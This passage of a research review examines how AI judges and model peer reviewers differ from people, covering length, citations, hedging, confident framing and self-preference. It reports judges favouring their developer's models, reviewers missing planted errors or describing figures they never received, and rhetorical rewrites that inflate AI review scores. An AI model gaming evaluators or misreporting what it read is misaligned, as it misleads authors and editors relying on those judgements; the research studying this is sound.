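Suppose people and a judge both give length a weight of 0.3, but half of the remaining variation in the judge's score is noise. An ordinary regression of the human score on the judge's score and length would then give β = 2 and γ = −0.3. A judge that overrates length, with a weight of 0.5, would still get a γ of −0.1. The estimate reaches zero only when the judge's weight is 0.6, twice that of people. The negative coefficients are therefore good evidence that people in these datasets liked length, but weaker evidence that the judges gave it less weight than people did.

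The pattern across judges fits this reading but doesn't prove it. All six also gave creative and engaging answers less credit than Chatbot Arena's users did, and for every judge the creativity coefficient is between 0.59 and 0.68 times the length coefficient. Maia Polo and colleagues think the judges may have inherited common biases from similar training. But all six judges were compared with the same human votes, so some of the resemblance could come from the voters. The researchers explain the creativity gap by saying that users come to the site to play, whereas nobody told the judges to value creativity. But the prompt for the three open judges did ask them to consider creativity and novelty when needed, so the explanation doesn't quite work for them.

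GPT-4o-mini also sorted the Chatbot Arena queries into technical and non-technical ones. On technical queries, none of the gaps between people and judges was statistically significant, which the researchers take as a hint that the gaps arise mainly over subjective questions. This null result is weak evidence for that. The length coefficients on technical queries run from −0.60 to −2.36, about as large as on the full set, and those for bold text run from +0.28 to +0.90. All of them were significant before the researchers corrected for testing dozens of features. The researchers acknowledge that the smaller sample had less power to detect gaps, and three of the six length gaps also lost significance on the non-technical queries.

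### The conflict with length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a reference model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Yann Dubois and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that judges overrate long answers, and argues that adjusting the scores for length brings them closer to people's preferences. If judges underrate long answers, the adjustment should move the scores further from those preferences.

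Maia Polo and colleagues found that the choice of judge didn't explain the conflict, because GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, also had negative length coefficients (−0.49 on BigGen Bench and −0.90 on Chatbot Arena). They think the likely cause is that Bridge compares individual answers, while length-controlled AlpacaEval compares whole models by their average scores over many answers. They consider comparing individual answers more direct and more reliable.

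The two results may not conflict, because they could both correctly describe the same judge. The noisy judge described earlier gives length a weight of 0.5, while people give it 0.3. Over hundreds of answers by the same model, most of the noise cancels out, but the excess weight of 0.2 remains. A model that usually writes long answers will therefore rank higher than people would rank it, and adjusting for length will improve the ranking. But fitting Bridge to individual pairs from the same judge gives a γ of −0.1, which appears to show that the judge underrates length. Whether GPT-4-Turbo is such a judge depends on β and on the weight people give to length.

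### When judges pick the longer answer

A simpler approach is to count how often a judge picks the longer answer when it disagrees with people. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and ran three judges on a sample. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs and picked the longer answer in 248 of them (59%). Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 248 of 432 disagreements (57%) and Llama 4 Scout in 232 of 431 (54%). Jahan and colleagues call GPT-4o and Gemini biased towards length and Llama nearly balanced.

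To interpret these counts, one needs to know how often people chose the shorter answer in the whole sample. A judge can only overrule a choice of the shorter answer if people made that choice. GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time, which implies about 1,370 pairs. Three possible base rates give quite different pictures:

| People chose the shorter answer in | GPT-4o overruled their shorter choices | GPT-4o overruled their longer choices |
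|---|---|---|
| 40% of pairs | 45% of the time | 21% of the time |
| 50% of pairs | 36% of the time | 25% of the time |
| 59% of pairs | 31% of the time | 31% of the time |

In the last row, GPT-4o has no length bias. It makes mistakes at the same rate whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer, and more of its mistakes favour the longer answer only because people chose the shorter one more often. Jahan and colleagues don't report how often people chose the longer answer. Whatever that rate was, GPT-4o chose the longer answer 77 more times than people did (248 − 171), but random mistakes could also produce that gap if people leaned towards short answers.

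The agreement rate of about 69% also shows how noisy a judge's verdicts, or people's, can be. Jahan and colleagues found that a simple statistical model, using nine ratings of each answer for qualities such as completeness and grammar, predicted people's choices about as well as the language models did. In that model, coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest positive weights, and conciseness had a smaller one (0.17). People seem to want complete answers without wasted words, which is hard to capture with a single preference for longer or shorter answers.

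### Length and citations in scientific answers

Some datasets allow separate estimates of what people and judges reward. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied answers to scientific questions that cite their sources. Their larger dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons judged by 102 researchers. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open models in both orders and fitted a separate regression to each reader's choices. The regressions control for the model that wrote each answer, the subject and the type of question, so length shouldn't look attractive just because a good model happens to write long answers.

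The table shows how much the chance that a reader chooses an answer changes, in percentage points, when the difference in a feature rises by one standard deviation. Values marked "ns" are not statistically significant.

| Reader | Longer answer | More varied sources | More citations | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 (ns) | +1.8 | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +10.1 | +7.5 | −2.1 | +11.3 |
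| Gemma 3-27B | +11.1 | +5.2 | +1.4 (ns) | +13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | +9.4 | +6.2 | −0.4 (ns) | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.0 (ns) | +7.0 | −12.8 | +9.2 |

Here three of the four judges clearly favour longer answers, while people don't. The fourth, Skywork, is the only one trained specifically to compare answers, and Hou and colleagues suggest that this training may have removed the preference.

Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers more than people did on SciArena, but less than people did on the smaller dataset, ResearchQA. ResearchQA has only 169 usable pairs, judged by people who have doctorates or are working towards them. In this dataset, each standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 21.4 points with people and by 5.9 to 11.2 points with the three models. The models' preference for length was similar in both datasets, so the reversal came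 mainly from a large shift in what people chose.

Hou and colleagues attribute this to differences in the annotators, the procedure and the answers they compared. The difference in answers may matter a good deal, because every ResearchQA pair compares an answer from GPT-4.1-mini with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash. If people preferred one of those models for reasons other than length, and it also wrote more, that preference could appear in the regression as an effect of length. The SciArena analysis is much less vulnerable to this problem because it covers 23 models.

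The results for citations are similarly mixed. Both people and judges preferred a wider spread of sources. This preference was stronger among judges on SciArena, but stronger among people on ResearchQA (+11.7 points, against 4.4 to 8.8 for Llama, Gemma and Qwen). People preferred fewer citations overall in both datasets. Skywork had a much stronger preference for fewer citations on SciArena, while Gemma and Qwen showed no reliable preference either way. None of these differences is a reversal, and the results are some evidence against the idea that simply adding references makes a judge prefer an answer.

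The difference between human and model preferences that matters most for checking sources concerns broken references. In some ResearchQA answers, a citation number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or an entry has no number pointing to it. These mismatches lowered the chance that people preferred an answer by 10.1 points per standard deviation, but had no reliable effect on any of the judges. A missing entry makes a source harder to look up, and the judges had less reason to notice because, unlike the annotators, they couldn't open the cited sources.

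The wording of a judge's prompt explains less of the disagreement over length than one might expect. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction on SciArena not to let length influence the verdict, each judge kept at least 97% of its decisions. In the Bridge study, the three open judges' Chatbot Arena prompt included a request for concise answers, which could have lowered their length coefficients. But the GPT judges' coefficients were also negative, and their prompt had no such request. A more thorough change to the prompt, such as a rubric that rewards depth, might well have a larger effect.

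### Features that nobody chose in advance

The studies above start with a list of features that the researchers suspected mattered. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) used a program to find the features instead. The study took 27,734 pairs from three sets of human preferences, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged every pair. These judges are much more recent than Bridge's, though newer models have since replaced them.

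The program turns each answer into an embedding and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to represent each difference with only a few of 32 features. GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature based on the five pairs in which it was strongest. A second model tested each description on 100 further pairs, and 18 of the 32 passed. For each of these features, the researchers estimated how much it changes the chance that people and each judge will prefer an answer, holding the difference in word count fixed.

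On one feature, all three judges leaned towards answers that focus on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that stress flexibility or accepting uncertainty. If someone asks how to settle into a new city, for example, the first kind of answer might propose a weekly schedule, and the second might advise staying open to whatever turns up.

This reversal is only partly about presentation, because a schedule and a suggestion to stay open are different advice. On questions about how to live, "embracing uncertainty" probably refers more to an attitude to life than to the wording of a claim, so the result may not be connected with the penalty that judges gave hedges in the EMBER benchmark.

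Another reversal, closer to presentation, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. It preferred answers that mention the limitations of AI to answers that express a personal stance without such disclaimers, while people and the other two judges leaned the other way. Most of the remaining gaps were differences in the strength of a shared preference. For instance, both people and judges preferred answers about emotions and empathy to answers about personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was stronger by at least seven percentage points.

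Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments giving academic or legal advice. On the academic questions, they report that GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments, while Reddit's users favoured shorter, more casual ones. On the legal questions, users gave high ratings to automated comments that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. If that is right, the preference is worrying, because an outside resource is one of the few things in a comment that lets a reader check the advice.

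The Reddit data are odd, though, because GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit's users on only about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, and the paper doesn't explain why. On the general pairs, the three judges agreed with people 68% to 71% of the time. The low figure also fits badly with the long-form question data from Jahan and colleagues, whose sample was about 40% Reddit comments from a version of the same collection. If GPT-4o had agreed with Reddit's users only 30% of the time, it would have needed to agree with people on about 96% of the other pairs to reach its overall 69%.

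The subjects and the judges differ, so the clash of taste may be real. But swapped labels, with the losing comment marked as the winner, would also turn 70% agreement into 30%. If that happened, Reddit's users preferred longer, more formal academic advice, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them. Neither Reddit result should carry much weight until someone checks the labels.

The general pairs also give evidence on whether judges favour their own developer's models. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people didn't, the feature for complying with or refusing an inappropriate request was also active. GPT-5.1's apparent preference for familiar prose could therefore partly reflect how it judges refusals.

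### Agreeing on the qualities and disagreeing on the winner

Two readers can choose different answers because they notice different things, or because they notice the same things but value them differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to separate these two causes for 21 judges, using 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer in a pair and was asked separately which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or detail.

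When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. These figures exclude two judges that were badly swayed by the order of the answers, and any attribute verdict that changed with the order. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful.

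Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gives each attribute, by using its attribute verdicts to predict which response it chose as the winner. These weights are the same kind of quantity as a and βa + γ in the Bridge formula. Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between two halves of the data, but they differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Even models from the same family differed. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

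Agreement was high on average but weaker on some attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66.0% of the time on which answer had the more correct final result, and 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Chance would give about 50%. So some of the disagreement over winners is disagreement about the facts, where one judge must be wrong.

Seven people judged 23 selected cases in the same way. On the 21 cases where the models had disagreed, the people agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. This makes it plausible that people and judges also differ mainly in what they value. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers selected both the cases and the two or three attributes for each, and seven people's verdicts on 23 cases are far too few to estimate human weights for 87 attributes.

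Judges may be able to tell which answer is more accurate but give accuracy little weight, which could explain why their preferences didn't track the concrete measures in SOS-Bench, the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues built. That result alone doesn't show that judges differ from people, because the preferences of voters who can't check an answer's facts may not track such measures either. The JudgeProfile data don't rule this out.

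*JudgeProfile* also shows how much the length result depends on where the labels come from. Verbose answers tended to be preferred in the Nectar dataset and rejected in PPE Best-of-K. Neither dataset has human labels, since Nectar's came from an AI and PPE's come from a benchmark's own criteria. Tuning a judge on Nectar would teach it to reward length, while tuning it on PPE Best-of-K would teach it to penalize length.

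### Why these data cannot settle cause

In these datasets, no one lengthened an answer while keeping everything else about it the same. Longer answers tend to contain more facts and examples, and they may come from better models. Judges and people who prefer longer answers could be responding to any of these things, and not necessarily to the same ones.

Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers have measured. Hou and colleagues, for example, account for how much of an answer's content is missing from its rival, but their measure doesn't show whether the extra content is correct or useful. Maia Polo and colleagues state that their coefficients are associations, which unmeasured features and the selection of users could distort.

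The effects of features that tend to occur together are hard to separate, even when researchers measure all of them. Maia Polo and colleagues ran two tests in which they knew the right answer, with GPT-4o-mini standing in for the human raters. In the first, they subtracted points directly from the judge's hidden scores for headers, lists, or bold and italic text, and Bridge estimated each penalty accurately. In the second, they instructed the judge to mark down one of these features. When they named headers, Bridge estimated a penalty of 1.0 for headers, with a wide margin of error, and 3.1 for lists. Perhaps the judge applied the instruction to lists too, or perhaps the fit attributed to lists some of the penalty for headers that appeared alongside them. Someone who saw only the coefficients would have concluded that the judge mainly penalized lists.

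Matched pairs avoid much of this, so even small experiments with them are useful alongside datasets of this size. Researchers can also change the presentation of answers in an existing dataset. Hou and colleagues altered only the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Random wrong years, impossible future years and scrambled titles each lowered the judges' preference for that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points.

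Since nothing else had changed, the reference list must have caused the drop. Strangely, all four judges penalised random past years more than future years, even though a future year is obviously wrong and a wrong past year usually takes a search to discover. A person checking the references would probably penalise future years more, but the altered lists were tested only on models.

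## Peer review, where models and people read the same papers

In peer review, models and people already score the same documents. A reviewer of a machine learning paper comments on its strengths and weaknesses and gives it an overall score to help a conference decide whether to accept it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can compare a model's scores with the human reviewers' scores.

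Reviewers are in short supply. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 received 19,814 submissions and needed about 80,000 reviews. Some reviewers use a model to improve their comments, and others seem to let it do the whole review. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial detector classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as model-written.

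Another large conference, ICML, has tried to manage this with a 2026 policy, described in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026). Authors and reviewers declare whether they want conservative or permissive use of models, and the conference pairs them accordingly. If model-aided reviews favoured model-aided papers, this pairing could make the problem worse.

### Confident and cautious versions of the same papers

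Macharla Vasu and colleagues took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which had accepted half of them, and produced versions with more confident and more cautious wording. Six models reviewed every version separately. They scored soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4, and the whole paper from 1 to 10. The researchers counted an overall score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
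|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 7 times (Claude Sonnet 4.6). These ratios leave out ties, and GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score 72% of the time. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL clearly preferred the confident versions, but this hardly ever changed a decision because their average scores, around 7 and 8, were far above the threshold.

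Claude Sonnet 4.6's 21.0% includes some decisions that would have changed anyway, since a model's score for the same paper varies from one run to the next. The experiment's other rewrites, which made papers sound more or less as if a native English speaker had written them, give an idea of how many. Sonnet changed its decision between those two versions on 16.0% of papers, about equally in each direction. Between the confident and cautious versions, it did so on 23.8%, nearly always in favour of the confident one, which made its acceptance rate 18.2 percentage points higher for the confident versions.

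The preference held for both accepted and rejected papers, though Gemini's was not statistically significant for rejected ones. It also held when the researchers varied how much of the reviewing guidance they left in the prompt. Across these prompts, Sonnet scored the confident version higher 7.4 to 9 times as often as the other version on a subset of 126 papers.

All six models gave the confident versions better scores for soundness, significance and evidence, so they were treating the wording as a sign of better science. Only three gave those versions significantly better scores for clarity, although a confident style could reasonably earn a better mark there.

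The models handled language proficiency more sensibly. Four rated the native-sounding versions as clearer, but none showed a significant preference in its overall scores. Confidence mattered more than native style when the two conflicted. Sonnet scored a confident paper in non-native style above a cautious one in native style 24% of the time, and did the opposite 4% of the time.

This null result covers only subtle differences, because the non-native versions were grammatical and publishable, with a slightly narrower vocabulary and less varied phrasing. It is not evidence about papers with language errors. To check that their method could detect a bias, the researchers told the reviewers to give weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then gave the native version the higher score 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

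### A penalty for hedging

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that model reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but their data point more towards a penalty for heavy hedging. The original papers averaged 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The confident versions are therefore much closer than the cautious ones to how researchers already write.

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Cautious |
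|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models gave the cautious versions lower average scores than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by about a tenth of a point. Sonnet and Gemini scored them lower. For Gemini, the drop from the original to the confident version was more than twice the gap between the confident and cautious versions, so rewriting itself seems to have lowered scores more than the choice of style did.

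The researchers also changed hedges and boosters separately and gave the edited versions to GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Gemini. Adding hedges to the confident versions, up to 7 per 1,000 words, lowered the scores from all three models. Sonnet scored the version with extra hedges lower for 39% of papers and higher for 6%. Removing the added boosters had a significant effect only with Sonnet, which scored the text higher with them. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered the scores from all three models.

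That last result is odd if models give higher scores to confident writing. A program inserted the boosters using word lists and simple rules, so some sentences may have been both hedged and emphatic, which reads badly. The overall pattern resembles that in short factual answers, where hedges lower scores much more than boosters do.

Some of the penalty may be legitimate, because the cautious versions had the lowest factual consistency score of any rewrites, and a reviewer could fairly read some of their wording as weaker claims. The most likely cause is hedging, not the amount of rewriting. The native-sounding versions kept only 57% of their matched sentences unchanged, compared with 72% for the cautious versions, yet they scored almost the same as the non-native versions.

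### Agreeing with people while responding to wording

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident versions, and its scores for the original papers were also the closest to those of human reviewers. The researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured agreement like this:

> alignment = 1 − |reviewer's score − average score from the other human reviewers|

For each paper, the researchers set one human reviewer aside and compared both that person and each model with the average of the other reviewers. Sonnet's alignment with that average was 0.882, compared with 0.835 for the human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were slightly below the human reviewers, at 0.811 and 0.791.

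Sonnet's average scores for the confident and cautious versions differed by 0.41 points, which is under 5% of the range from 1 to 10. Even if a shift of that size moved every score directly away from the human average, alignment would fall only to about 0.84, still level with people. But the small shift was enough to change many decisions because Sonnet's average score for the original papers was 4.68, very close to the acceptance threshold of 4.5.

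The alignment measure also favours a reviewer who gives middling scores. Suppose three people score a paper 3, 5 and 7. When each is compared with the average of the other two, the gaps are 3, 0 and 3 points, or 2 on average. A model that gives every paper a 5 without reading it has gaps of 1, 0 and 1 from those same averages, or about 0.7 on average, so it would appear better aligned than the people.

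Sonnet did better, scoring the accepted paper higher in about 71% of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, where guessing would give 50%. This shows some ability to recognise what reviewers value, but it doesn't show whether wording affects the score. Even high agreement on the original papers could come partly from a shared dislike of hedging.

### How wording affects human reviewers

The experiment's biggest gap is that no people reviewed the rewritten papers, so it can't show whether people would be less affected than the models. The human studies that Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite suggest that style can affect people too.

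Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate abstracts lower when the same scientific content is written in non-native-like English. Saposnik and colleagues (2014) found that submissions to the journal *Stroke* from non-English-speaking countries received lower priority scores and were less likely to be accepted, even after adjusting for other differences between submissions. Sayegh and colleagues (2024) found a modest link between writing style and recommendations in a simulated review.

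People may be more biased than the models about language proficiency. The comparison is loose because the human experiment used abstracts, the model experiment used full papers, and the rewrites were different. None of these studies tests how people respond to a paper with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, which human reviewers might well find tiresome.

### Polishing and persuasive framing

Authors are more likely to ask a model to polish a paper than to fill it with hedges. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing while trying to preserve the content. With 40% of the text polished, a model reviewer's average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The acceptance threshold was 6, so a gain this size could matter for a borderline paper. But no people scored the polished papers, and some of the gain may reflect better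 writing that people would appreciate too.

*LLM-REVal* makes the broader claim that model reviewers overrate papers written by models. Its main reviewer, DeepSeek-R1, compared 100 human papers with 100 model-written papers on the same topics. It scored the model's paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper higher in 26%. The researchers then showed people the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, and they chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model's paper 33.3% of the time.

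Those percentages correspond to 17 and 10 judgements out of 30. They show that people often disagreed with the model on the pairs where its preference was strongest, but 30 judgements are too few to show that people generally prefer the human papers. The disagreement need not be about style, because the model that wrote the papers had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, which gives an expert good reason to mark the papers down.

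Li, Gu and colleagues suggest that the reviewer favored features of model prose such as its varied vocabulary. The proportion of distinct words was 0.43 in the model's papers and 0.26 in the human ones. But this proportion tends to fall as a text gets longer, and the model's papers were shorter, so length may explain some of the difference. The reviewer's preference for these shorter papers counts against the idea that model reviewers simply reward length.

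In a larger experiment, described in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 ICLR papers in several ways and five models review the rewritten versions. Scores changed most with how strongly a paper emphasised its evidence and novelty, and somewhat less with how broadly it framed its findings. More complex vocabulary and sentence structure made almost no difference. On average, presenting the evidence strongly rather than weakly raised the chance of a score of 6 or more, enough for a weak acceptance, by 13 percentage points.

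The effect of emphasising novelty arose mostly because understating it lowered scores, which fits the results on hedging. When the rewriters applied all the favourable changes together, Claude Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average, but GPT-5.5's gained only 0.03. One reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, gave most kinds of rewrite lower scores than the originals. A stricter reviewing prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't make them consistently less sensitive to framing.

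These rewrites were less tightly controlled than word swaps because the rewriters could reorganise the text and change captions and tables. They were told to preserve the findings, but the automatic checks covered things such as citations, code and labels, not whether each claim kept its meaning. Drawing attention to a comparison can also help a reader understand the evidence. Without human reviewers, it's hard to say how much of the higher score was a mistake.

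### Errors that model reviewers miss

Sensitivity to wording would matter less if model reviewers reliably caught errors in papers. Alharbi tested this with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers had given average scores of 3.4 to the clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to the borderline ones and 6.8 to the clearly accepted ones. Given only the text, both models gave every group an average score between 7.0 and 7.2.

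Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. One kind of error is an abstract that reports a different speed-up from the results section, and another is a sentence that reverses the direction of an effect. Each error could be detected from other evidence in the paper. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. Neither model found any of the reversed effects with the ordinary prompt.

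Including the figures raised Qwen's average scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and led both models to find fewer of the planted errors. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models hadn't received. Figures are part of a paper's evidence, so a higher score doesn't necessarily show a bias towards presentation, but a reviewer with more evidence should find more errors.

Both models are well behind the current ones, so 12.1% is a poor estimate of what a model would find in late 2026. The results show that these models checked badly, but Alharbi didn't ask people to look for the planted errors, so we don't know how much better a busy human reviewer would have done.

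### Complex words in abstracts

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) analysed the abstracts of 99,277 articles from a British national assessment of research. In many fields, length and linguistic complexity were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts'.

This suggests that ChatGPT favours complex prose more than experts do, but ChatGPT's scores were for individual articles, while the expert scores were for whole departments. An article's wording would correlate less with its department's score than with its own, even if ChatGPT and the experts judged prose the same way.

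*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) uses human scores for 32,638 individual ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. Its main measure is how much an abstract uses long words that are not technical terms. If the link between these words and human scores changes over the years, either the reviewers or the papers may have changed.

To separate changes in human taste from changes in the papers, Zheng used 81,850 model reviews of the same conference's papers, all generated in early 2025 with one family of models and one prompt. Since the model reviewer was the same for every year, any trend in its preferences should come from the papers. Subtracting that trend from the human one leaves the change in human taste, if changes in the papers affect both kinds of reviewer in the same way.

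The table shows how much higher a paper's score was, in standard deviations, when its abstract was at the 90th percentile for a feature instead of the middle.

| Feature of the abstract | People, 2018–2020 | People, 2023–2025 | Model, 2018–2020 | Model, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long non-technical words | +0.075 | +0.002 | +0.109 | +0.094 |
| Varied sentence length | +0.045 | +0.052 | −0.020 | −0.001 |

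In the early papers, people and the model both gave higher scores to papers with long words. By 2023–2025, people's scores were no longer related to long words, but the model still scored papers with them higher. Forty random word lists put through the same analysis didn't produce a similar divergence, so a general weakening of the link between text and scores probably doesn't explain it.

Zheng suggests that people stopped valuing elaborate vocabulary once language models made it easy to produce. This is plausible, but the yearly estimates are noisy, and the human preference had already fallen close to zero in 2020 before recovering. Some of the recent reviews classed as human were also written with help from models. If those reviewers adopted the model's taste, the change among people working alone would be larger than the measured change.

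The result is harder to reconcile with the rhetoric experiment, in which more complex vocabulary barely changed scores. The model reviewers in that experiment were newer, and Zheng measured wording only in the abstract, although the model read the whole paper. Complex words may also accompany some other quality that raised the older model's scores. The experiment is better evidence about current model reviewers because it changed the vocabulary directly.

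### Reviews that models helped to write

Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 published reviews of about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers, with one review of each paper classified as human-written and the other as model-written. The average score was 4.43 in the model-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The paper's abstract describes the difference as a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3.

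The comments differed more than the scores. Human reviews were 32% more likely than model-written ones to name clarity as a strength and 58% more likely to name it as a weakness. Model-written reviews were more likely to discuss reproducibility and scalability. A model sorted the comments into these categories, so the exact percentages depend on its classifications.

Model-written reviews therefore comment less on presentation, even though experiments show that it can change a model's scores. An editor who finds no comments on the writing may assume that the score reflects only the science. In the confidence experiment, the effect appeared under soundness and evidence, where an editor would be least likely to suspect it.

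Sharma and colleagues looked at model-aided reviews, in which a person may have written much of the text. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each document came from a model, and classed it as model-aided if the share was above 15%. Their ICLR data for 2024 and 2025 seem at first to show that model-aided reviews favour model-aided papers:

| Paper | Average score, human reviews | Average score, model-aided reviews | Difference |
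|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Model-aided | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Model-aided reviews gave higher scores than unaided reviews to both model-aided and unaided papers, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for model-aided papers. The larger gap could reflect a preference for familiar prose, like the one models showed when choosing between human-written and model-written product descriptions, or a difference in quality between the two groups of papers.

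To account for quality, Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra generosity towards model-aided papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, which was not quite statistically significant. They also found no significant extra generosity in a regression on accepted papers.

The likely explanation is that model-aided reviews are lenient towards weak papers, and weak papers are more often model-aided. Among papers that a separate human reviewer had scored 3 or lower, 6.2% were model-aided, compared with 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher. Model-aided reviews rated the low-scoring papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, and the gap almost disappeared for better papers.

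Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o show the same effect more strongly. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. If it gives 6.5 to two papers that people scored 3 and 6, its score is 3.5 points higher than theirs for the first and 0.5 higher for the second, even though it treated both papers the same. People gave model-aided papers lower scores on average, so GPT-4o appeared to favour those papers. This apparent favour disappeared among accepted papers.

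A small preference for model-aided papers could still exist. One regression found a significant effect of about half a point for papers of middling quality, and the same-paper comparisons within each quality group included only 333 model-aided papers in total. People who use a model to write reviews may also be more lenient to begin with. But most of the apparent preference in these records comes from model-aided reviews giving weak papers scores that are too high, whether or not a model helped write the papers.

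## Experiments on what people prefer and what they can check

A reviewer's score doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice an error, and most of the human data that researchers compare with model judges have the same limit. The EMBER graders sorted answers into right and wrong, but they had a reference answer, which people checking a model's work usually don't have.

### Lawyers and the longer document

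Asking people directly whether a text is correct doesn't solve the problem. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, gave 33 lawyers and 42 law students two acknowledgements of debt, documents in which a debtor confirms owing money. People had written both, aiming for comparable quality, and both met Czech legal requirements. One was about 200 words and the other about 250.

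Participants rated each document's correctness from 1 to 5. The longer document averaged 4.67 and the shorter one 4.24. Of the 75 participants, 34 rated the longer one higher, 9 rated the shorter one higher, and the rest rated them equally.

The documents were not matched, since the longer one explained the origin of the debt in more detail and with a clearer structure, which a lawyer could reasonably value. But each document was also labelled "AI-generated" or "human-crafted", and the labels completely changed the result.

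| Labels | Longer document | Shorter document | Rated longer one higher | Rated shorter one higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer "human", shorter "AI" (39 people) | 4.87 | 4.00 | 26 | 0 |
| Longer "AI", shorter "human" (36 people) | 4.44 | 4.50 | 7 | 9 |

(The rows show 33 people favouring the longer document, one fewer than the paper's total.) If the two effects simply add up, the longer document gained about 0.4 points from its text, and a "human" label added nearly 0.5. The labels were false half the time and were unrelated to whether the documents would hold up legally.

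Neither document contained a planted error, so the ratings can't show who would have found one. They do show that when people are asked whether a document is correct, their answers depend partly on things that don't affect its correctness.

### Readers who like model-edited science

Model judges often favour model-written prose, and people don't reliably dislike it. *LLM or Human?* found that readers preferred model-edited abstracts overall.

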